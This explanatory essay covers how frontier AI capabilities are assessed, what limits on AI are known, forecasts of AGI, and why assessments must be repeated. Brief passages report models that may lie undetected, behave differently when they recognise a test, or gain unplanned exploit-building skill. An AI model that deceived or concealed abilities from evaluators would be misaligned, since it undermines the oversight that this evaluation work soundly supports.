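# The limits of what is known about AI, and how to keep assessing systems as they become more capable

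## What is assessed, and the words used for it

Capability assessment is the work of finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The people who do it set tests, run experiments and watch systems in ordinary use. Their reasons differ: a developer has to decide whether to release a new model, a hospital whether to rely on one, a government whether to step in. Most of the effort now goes into general-purpose systems, which can write text and computer code, answer questions about pictures and carry out tasks on a computer. (Earlier AI programs mostly did one thing, such as playing Go, and it was correspondingly easier to find out how well they did it.)

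The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for an international summit in 2023, uses the term for models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", which then meant the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition depends on the date, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model.

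### How a model gets its abilities

Engineers write the training procedure that produces a frontier model's abilities, rather than writing the abilities line by line. The model is a neural network, made of a great many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training changes these weights.

Pre-training is the first stage. A program feeds the network text, and the network predicts the next word. Its first predictions are random. After an error, the procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by more than 100 independent experts, this takes billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Learning to predict words can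 produce a useful machine because the text includes proofs, programs and chemistry lessons. The UK government noted that a network that predicts code and mathematics well is also more likely to solve programming puzzles and mathematics problems.

In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. The score sometimes comes from people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code to see whether it works. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer have made their clearest gains in these subjects. Tasks that are easy to score in training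 are also easy to score in a test, so good test results may come mostly from the kinds of task that training has improved most.

Developers aim at some skills, especially coding, but they have no specification of everything the finished model will be able to do. They can forecast its average error at next-word prediction fairly well, because that error falls in a regular way as computing power and data grow. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. But the UK government wrote in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a model would gain from more training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no improvement. Some skills seem to arrive suddenly, though researchers dispute how to interpret those cases.

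So developers find out afterwards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, describes one such discovery. Google DeepMind built Veo 3 to generate video. Its researchers then gave it a picture and a written instruction and looked at what it did with visual problems, across more than 18,000 generated videos. Veo 3 could find its way through mazes and simulate objects floating in water, though nobody had trained it for either. (Specialised models still did better on most of the individual tasks.)

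A more worrying case came in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks; its skill at attacking software grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Pre-training text presumably contains plenty about computer security, so this should mean only that the model had no dedicated exercises. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) still called the result a step-change over earlier frontier models. They were most concerned that the model could turn a flaw in a program into a working piece of an attack, and then join such pieces into a complete one. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations instead of releasing the model generally.

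The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes models of this kind as "grown, not built", and concludes from this that testing cannot prove a model is unable to lie. If a model is tested in a hundred situations where it might lie, a single lie is strong evidence that it can, but it may still be able to lie even if it never does so in the tests.

Even if the hundred situations were a random sample of everything the model will ever meet, a clean record could not rule out lying in about 3% of cases, because a model that lies that often would still have about a 5% chance of passing every test. A hundred tests would have a 99% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but a million users with one conversation each would see it about a hundred times. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Two researchers later found that when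 they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which no sensible test plan would have included, it replied with a definition of the word "distribute".

### Model, system and harness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems. Its example of a model is GPT-5, and its example of a system is ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. An assessor has to say whether a result describes the model or the system, because a filter in the system may block an answer that the model would have given, or a web search may supply a fact that the model lacks.

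Testers also put software around a model. This software, called a harness (many writers say "scaffold" or "scaffolding"), gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. A model becomes an agent, able to pursue a goal over many steps, when its harness lets it plan, act and take in the results. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, a public ranking, lists models together with their harnesses, such as GPT-6 Astra with Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code. Because each of those harnesses comes from the model's own developer, the two entries differ in both model and harness, and the ranking alone cannot show how much of any gap between them is due to the models.

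Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the best performance from a system. Sometimes very little is needed. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no change to the weights. In assessment, capability means what a system can do when given a fair chance, and a low score may come from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers. The UK government warned in 2023 that researchers and users frequently found abilities that tests before release had missed.

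What a system can do is different from what it tends to do. A locksmith can open the neighbours' front door but almost never does. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model and its tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists tests of cybersecurity skill separately from an alignment assessment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

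Tendencies can take time to appear. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before putting the model to wider use among its staff, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Assessors also need to consider tendency when they study capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and a dangerous capability can go undetected if a model behaves differently under test.

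### Scores, and the people behind "human-level"

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, each with several very similar answer options, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. GPQA Diamond is close to saturation. The best accuracy reached 93% in 2025, so later models can improve on it by at most seven percentage points.

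A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. For GPQA Diamond, experts who checked the questions scored 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024. "Human-level" means equal to a stated baseline on a stated kind of task, and "superhuman" means better than it, so both words require naming the task and the people. Compared with those experts on GPQA Diamond, a model that scores 81% is at human level and one that scores 93% is superhuman.

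Whether a model counts as "human-level" can depend on which people it is compared with. For MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables, Stanford HAI uses the best human expert's score, 88.6%, as the threshold. The leading model in February 2026 scored 88.2%, just below it. The model might well have passed if the threshold had been a typical expert's score.

How AI compares with human intelligence depends on the task. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, Stanford HAI gives the best model 50.1% and people 90.1%. (Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the web version of the same chapter, has 50.6% for the model.) Children learn to read a clock years before they can attempt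 an Olympiad problem. A model has to find the hands, judge their positions and convert those into a time, and an error at any step makes the later steps wrong.

The clock score has also been changing. When the first ClockBench results appeared, the best model scored 13.3%, and The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that its typical error was an hour, compared with three minutes for people. The 50% figure dates from early 2026 and may already be out of date. The point about uneven abilities holds even if the score has changed, and researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

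Averaging benchmark results doesn't settle how AI compares with humans, because the average depends on which tasks are included. Stanford HAI puts different benchmarks on one scale by dividing the best model's score by the human baseline, which gives about 115% for GPQA Diamond and about 56% for the clock test. Different models may hold the two records, so these figures describe the state of the art rather than any one system. Their average is about 85%, which would suggest that AI is slightly below human level. Adding another science benchmark with the same result as GPQA Diamond would raise the average to about 95%, even though no system had changed.

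### Capability caution

In early January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. It was a follow-up to a meeting in Puerto Rico two years earlier, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The organisers drafted a list of principles from earlier reports on AI, surveyed attendees beforehand, had small groups revise the list at the conference, and then polled everyone on each version. Each of the 23 final principles had support from at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Principle 19 in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), called Capability Caution, is that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

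The principle advises only against relying on a limit that nobody has established. It does not assert that AI has no upper limit, or that machines will soon overtake people. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) went further and took the principle to mean that it is safer to assume no limit at all. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn interviewed, defended that reading by comparing it with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default. He argued that no harm is done if the assumption turns out to be wrong. *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness* makes a similar argument about explosives, that people who test a new one should not stand close to it on the assumption that it is weak.

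This is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for expensive precautions, since preparing for the worst case takes resources. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, another of Conn's interviewees, agreed with the principle "as a scientist" but disliked it because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He thought this a distraction from job losses and from terrorists with AI tools. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but finding out how much a given system would help a terrorist also requires testing its capabilities.

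The 90% is a share of the people at one conference, so no one should make too much of it. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) counts the Asilomar list among the "industry-driven" principles of the past decade and uses lessons from biotechnology to criticise its limits. The list still reached the California Legislature, where the text of a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), repeats Capability Caution word for word.

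Governments took up the question together in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union agreed there to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) commissioned a single report, due before the next summit, that would summarise existing research and not recommend policy. Its purpose was to maintain a shared understanding as capabilities increased, and the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called it "inaugural" and compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report became a series, with editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

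### The order of the work

Anyone who organises an assessment meets the remaining questions in roughly this order. The first are how far AI might go, what would count as evidence of a limit, and how soon a result goes out of date. Next come which tests to choose, whether a score means what it appears to mean, and how to track ability from one model to the next, for instance by the length of task that a system can complete (its time horizon). Some work has no answer key, but somebody still has to judge it. Test results may not match what happens in real use, so the assessor has to compare the two and then decide when to test again. The last questions are who does the testing, what they may see, and how to get the evidence to governments and the public in a form they can use.

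## What is known and not known about how far AI can go

Claims that AI cannot do something are of four kinds. Some rest on a mathematical proof, and some on the electricity, chips, data and money needed. Others report a weakness in current systems. Many describe one that has since been overcome. The claims differ a lot in how firm they are, and the firmest have the least bearing on what a particular system will be able to do next year.

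### Mathematical limits

Some questions about computer programs have no general solution. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can do this correctly for every program and input.

For the proof, suppose someone had written a checker that could always determine whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use it to build a contrary program, which takes the text of any program as its input. The contrary program runs the checker to find out whether that other program would stop if given its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, either answer from the checker is wrong, so no such checker can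 exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, which includes nearly everything an assessor might want to know. One example is "never prints the password". If you take a program that may or may not stop, suppress whatever it prints, and add a last line that prints the password, the new program prints the password exactly when the old one stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program prints the password would therefore also solve the halting problem.

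The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, so it doesn't imply that nothing about an AI system can ever be verified. Engineers do prove things about individual programs. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. It is also possible to build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

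A neural network is in one respect easier to assess than programs in general. Once training has fixed its weights, it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. If the length of prompts and answers is capped, it always stops, and somebody could in principle try every prompt. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, the number of possible 1,000-piece prompts is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is a 1 followed by about 80 zeros. An agent whose memory can grow without bound is closer to the programs Turing had in mind, but an assessor can still run it for 24 hours and observe what it does. Assessors therefore test a sample of situations mainly because there are too many to test them all, not because of Turing's proof.

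Mathematics also limits what AI itself can do. When chess is generalised to larger boards, the number of steps needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Weather forecasts lose their value after a couple of weeks because tiny measurement errors grow. But these limits apply to people too, so they aren't a reason for AI to stop at the human level. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians escape one mathematical limit, because they can see the truth of certain statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Most logicians reject the argument because it requires the mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

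### Energy, chips, data and money

Computing certainly has physical limits. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Today's chips use thousands of times more than that for a single switching operation, so they are still far from this limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that human-level intelligence does not require a large amount of power, and data centres can be much larger than a brain.

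Money runs out sooner. For next-word prediction, the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in 2020 was roughly

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

With that exponent, ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. Four tenfold increases would take a developer's budget from $1 billion to $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Progress that depended only on bigger budgets would therefore have to slow down.

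A small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in some useful skill, and better methods get more out of the same chips. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the year's gains in reasoning had come largely without larger training runs. But Mother Jones pointed out in November 2026 that the gains of the last few years came alongside huge amounts of new money and computing power, which may not continue. Both can be right, since developers also use computing power to run experiments and to let a finished model work longer on each problem.

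The supply of human-written text limits only some kinds of training. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion word-pieces of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A shortage would constrain models that learn by imitating text, but where a program can check the answer, a model can generate its own practice material and learn from the attempts that succeed.

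Chips and electricity are also bottlenecks. Most advanced chips come from one company's factories in Taiwan, and new factories and power lines take years to build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, counts trends in computing power among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because those trends follow from the economics of hardware. A shortage can delay a capability by years, which matters for planning, but it is poor evidence that the capability is impossible.

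### Weaknesses in present systems

Unreliability is the most familiar weakness of AI systems. A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never catches its own errors will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the task about 90% of the time. Because fairly small changes in the error rate can determine whether a system is useful for long tasks, a complaint about reliability may become outdated without any announced breakthrough.

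The other weakness is judgment in work where feedback comes late or is hard to interpret. A computer can play millions of chess games, each with a clear result. A manager who hires someone may need two years to find out whether it was a good decision, and never learns how the rejected applicant would have done. Developers therefore have few clear results to use for reinforcement learning. They can ask people to rate the model's decisions instead, but then the model learns to make decisions that raters approve of, which may not be good ones.

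Rob Wiblin, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, counts the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most or all of what people can). The best attempts to measure that gap include simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Bengio and colleagues reported success rates below 40% on simulated customer service and similar workplace tests, but that was in 2025. More recently, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used records from OpenAI and Google to argue that models still do far worse on real research tasks than benchmarks suggest.

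Observations like these are solid as descriptions of the systems that people tested. As predictions they have a bad record.

### Limits that have since fallen

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected 43. The errors can't explain the rise, because the 2025 models would have scored under 50% on a clean set even if the errors had lowered their scores by 42 percentage points.

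ARC-AGI-2 is a quite different kind of test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The best AI score was 3.0% in May 2025 and above 90% by July 2026. (On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, scores went from under 1% to over 60% between March and September 2026.)

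Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions written by experts in more than 100 fields. Bengio and colleagues reported that scores rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% that October. They rose much more slowly than on the other two tests, but still increased fivefold.

The latest example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that all the interesting zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers lie on one line. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner on November 19 whether it would still take several more years for an AI to prove it. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved that the zeros were at most 3/8 away from the line. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had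 announced a proof obtained with the company's models.

The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on it and all the steps passed. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is exactly the Riemann Hypothesis, but that statement is a tiny part of the file. Alessandro Maria Masullo also has a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, that other mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, a person proved the hypothesis at about the same time.

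All this is strong evidence against claims that AI could not do such things, but weaker evidence about what AI will do next. One reason is that people helped produce the most impressive result. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. This is an outsider's impression, not an experimental result, but a proof that took months of expert guidance does not show that a model can choose a research problem and carry it through by itself.

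Benchmarks also have a selection effect because their designers prefer tasks that a program can mark. Developers can train on those tasks too, so we should expect AI to overcome supposed limits fastest there. Clock-reading remained a limit for longer than Olympiad mathematics, so AI can take longer to master a task that looks easy than a hard one.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

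On the optimistic view, a model that learns to solve hard mathematics picks up habits that are useful everywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and dropping an approach that isn't working. The hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview gained without dedicated training gives this view some support. But hacking is also checkable, since an attack either works or fails, so this case shows a skill moving from one checkable field to another.

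Understanding AI describes the alternative, in which models "solve the toughest math problems but struggle to plan a wedding". Planning a wedding is hard in a different way from proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The planner has to deal with vague wishes, relatives who dislike each other and suppliers who don't respond, and has only one attempt.

Much of the disagreement about AI research concerns whether models' "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running, will keep improving as they become more capable. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts, assumes that taste rises with general ability and extrapolates the trend to estimate when models will surpass the best people. Someone who thinks that taste comes from years of slow and ambiguous feedback has no reason to trust that extrapolation. One test would be to have models choose among research directions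 and check later which choices were good. A steady rise in the models' success would favour the AI Futures Project's view, while a plateau as their mathematics scores kept climbing would favour the sceptics'.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Developers now use AI to do some of the work of developing AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop: a more capable model does more research, which adds to the total research effort and produces a still more capable model. He separates two questions that people often confuse: when AI will be able to do all of AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating even with fixed computing power.

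The second question depends on how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. As a simplified example, suppose a 10% improvement leads, through better research, to a further 11%. The next round brings about 12%, and the improvements keep growing until something else stops them. If the 10% leads to only 2% more, the next round brings 0.4%, and all the rounds together add up to 12.5%, which is useful but far from an explosion. Either outcome is possible, because some of the gain can be lost at each stage of the loop. Experiments have to wait for chips, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find than the earlier ones.

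In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. By this estimate, a 10% improvement in the example currently leads to a further improvement of 1% to 2%. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing at roughly twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure.

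Even an exact doubling would not show whether the process compounds. A company that gives its researchers a much better tool may work twice as fast from then on and never reach four times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, provided the acceleration compounds. Davidson thinks the report is a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner and only a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

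Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with them. He now thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove a good part of the acceleration. He also points out that the report covers only AI research. An AI that surpasses every AI researcher might still lack the data it needs to surpass surgeons or diplomats, and the report gives someone who already believed this no reason to change their mind. This seems right, though an automated AI researcher whose successors quickly became expert in fields with little data would be evidence against his view.

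### Human performance as a stopping point

Machines caught up with people at chess and Go long enough ago that we can see what happened afterwards. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one about 19 years later, in March 2016.

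Neither game shows any sign of a pause at the human level. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from and improved only by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Chess programs now have ratings above 3,500, while the highest that any person has reached is 2,882. (The ratings come from separate pools of players, so the difference is only indicative, but a gap of 600 points would mean that the person scores about 3% of the available points.)

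A game-playing program can be better than people on average and still be worse in some positions. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far better than any professional. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's mistakes.

Games are the best possible case for machines because they have fixed rules, an undisputed winner and as much practice as anyone can pay for. A system that learns mainly by imitating people may be limited by their ability, at least for a while. But nobody has found a mechanism that would stop AI in general at the human level. In a 2017 interview with Conn, Guruduth Banavar of IBM defined intelligence as the ability to process information from all possible sources to predict the future and adapt to it, and he saw no reason why machines could not do that. Human ability reflects the size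 of our heads, the length of our lives and what our ancestors needed, so it would be a coincidence if machines had the same limit.

### What the forecasters expect

The best-known sceptics hold different positions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to large language models but believes that machines can reach human-level intelligence with a different design. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), from the French magazine Alliancy, he calls the models "not a viable path" to that goal. A language model that learned an unfamiliar practical job about as quickly as a person would be evidence against him. People might disagree about whether it counted, because developers keep adding parts to their systems, and both sides could claim a successful hybrid.

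In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. He does not think the Riemann proof shows he was wrong, because real AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. By the same reasoning, a system that did work of that difficulty in several unrelated fields without such guidance ought to change his mind.

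Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Another year or two of progress at the 2026 rate would count against this. Naam expects progress that is extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and denies only that it will run away. He says he could be wrong and that better data are needed. The strongest evidence against his view would be acceleration that increased spending could not explain.

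Among those who expect more, the AI Futures Project gives the most detailed forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. The simple methods they tried gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of these methods start from the same recent figures for Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also say that METR's finding surprised them, because even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026. This error is a reason to doubt the model's next forecast, although the model underestimated the speed-up rather than overestimating it. The forecast will have failed if 2027 ends without a deliberate slowdown and developers still need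 their human researchers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". His company also forecasts the nearest date of anyone for highly capable AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a March 2025 document in which Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and we will soon know whether the forecast was right. Anthropic sells AI, which is a reason to be cautious about its optimism, but it also sees unreleased models that outsiders don't.

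Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is much less precise. In 2023 he guessed that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His main reason was that thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and then pool what they learn by combining their weights, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words. The guess covers 2028 to 2043, so little that happens in the next year could refute it.

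The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of people instead of building a model. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before the summer's benchmark results and the METR report. It has said that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

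These dates look less comparable alongside their definitions. The two survey targets at the bottom of the table come from Sarma and colleagues' summary of a questionnaire that AI researchers answered in 2023.

| Target | What would have to be true | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Anthropic, in Redwood Research) | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
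| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
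| High-level machine intelligence (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (Sarma and colleagues) | Machines are capable of the work and the economy has actually adopted them | Median 2116 |

The estimates in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Some of that gap is reasonable, since employers may be slow to adopt a machine that works, but the wording of a question also affects the answers more than it should. Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a single definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog *thezvi* that people also use "timelines" to mean the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and advises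 having a plan that works whether or not it arrives.

Better definitions would not resolve all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force people to change their minds. For example, they think the assumptions behind the longer timelines would need revision if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI did more than half of AI research.

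The AI Futures Project's forecasts have become both later and earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the whole team settled on 2027 for the superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone.

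## Why one assessment does not last

With forecasts this unsettled, developers and governments have to rely on tests of the systems that exist. But test results go out of date too. The case for repeating assessments rests on four premises:

1. Nobody has established a ceiling on what AI systems will be able to do.
2. Training gives models abilities that nobody specified.
3. A model can become more capable after training, through new tools, more computing time or a better harness.
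4. People base decisions on the most recent result, even when it no longer describes the system.

If all four are true, people can end up trusting a reassuring result about a system that has since become dangerous.

### How well the premises hold up

Physics and mathematics limit what AI can do, but no known limit is close enough to current systems to make another test pointless. Reassessment would still be worthwhile if researchers discovered a ceiling on AI capability, provided today's systems were well below it.

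Veo 3's maze-solving and Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software are good evidence that training produces abilities nobody specified. These cases don't show that every new model will have unexpected abilities, and many improvements are gradual and expected. But nobody knows in advance which models will have them, so assessors have to test every new model.

A model's ability can also grow while its weights stay the same. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who can check each attempt can tell which ones worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes particularly large recent gains on complex reasoning tasks to models using more computing power before they answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al.,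 2026) adds that misuse is hard to anticipate when a model's ability depends so much on prompts and tools.

Retesting after every change a firm makes to its system may not be enough. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which an agent's performance also changed at times when the firm had recorded no new release. Changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement until the researchers adjusted for them.

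Whether an old result should still support a decision depends on how much confidence it justifies now. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, write the rule as

take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here E is the available evidence, Conf(D | E) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence justifies the decision, and τ(D) is a threshold that people set in advance. The threshold is higher where mistakes could kill people. In the paper's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when clinicians overrule it and monitors it for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. If the model starts to do worse on new patients, the first hospital has a good chance of noticing, but the second may keep reporting 94%.

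An assessor can also give a result an explicit scope and expiry date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this for an agent that writes code for products. Its claim that people can adequately oversee the agent is valid for three months, and only for a stated model version, harness and set of permissions. This is sensible, though the unexplained changes reported in *Reliability of AI Agents* suggest that somebody should also monitor performance during the three months.

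Continuous assessment can include tests that are run only occasionally. *R-BED* (2026) proposes combining calendar-based reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessment after particular events. How often to do each is a separate decision.

### Systems near or above human ability

As systems approach human ability, their work becomes harder to grade. A teacher can mark an essay by a weaker writer, but may miss the flaws in an argument by a much better thinker. Mathematicians could use Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no such program exists for a business strategy or a plan for a hospital. Graders who cannot find the errors in such work will give it high marks, and those marks will mostly reflect the graders' ability to find errors.

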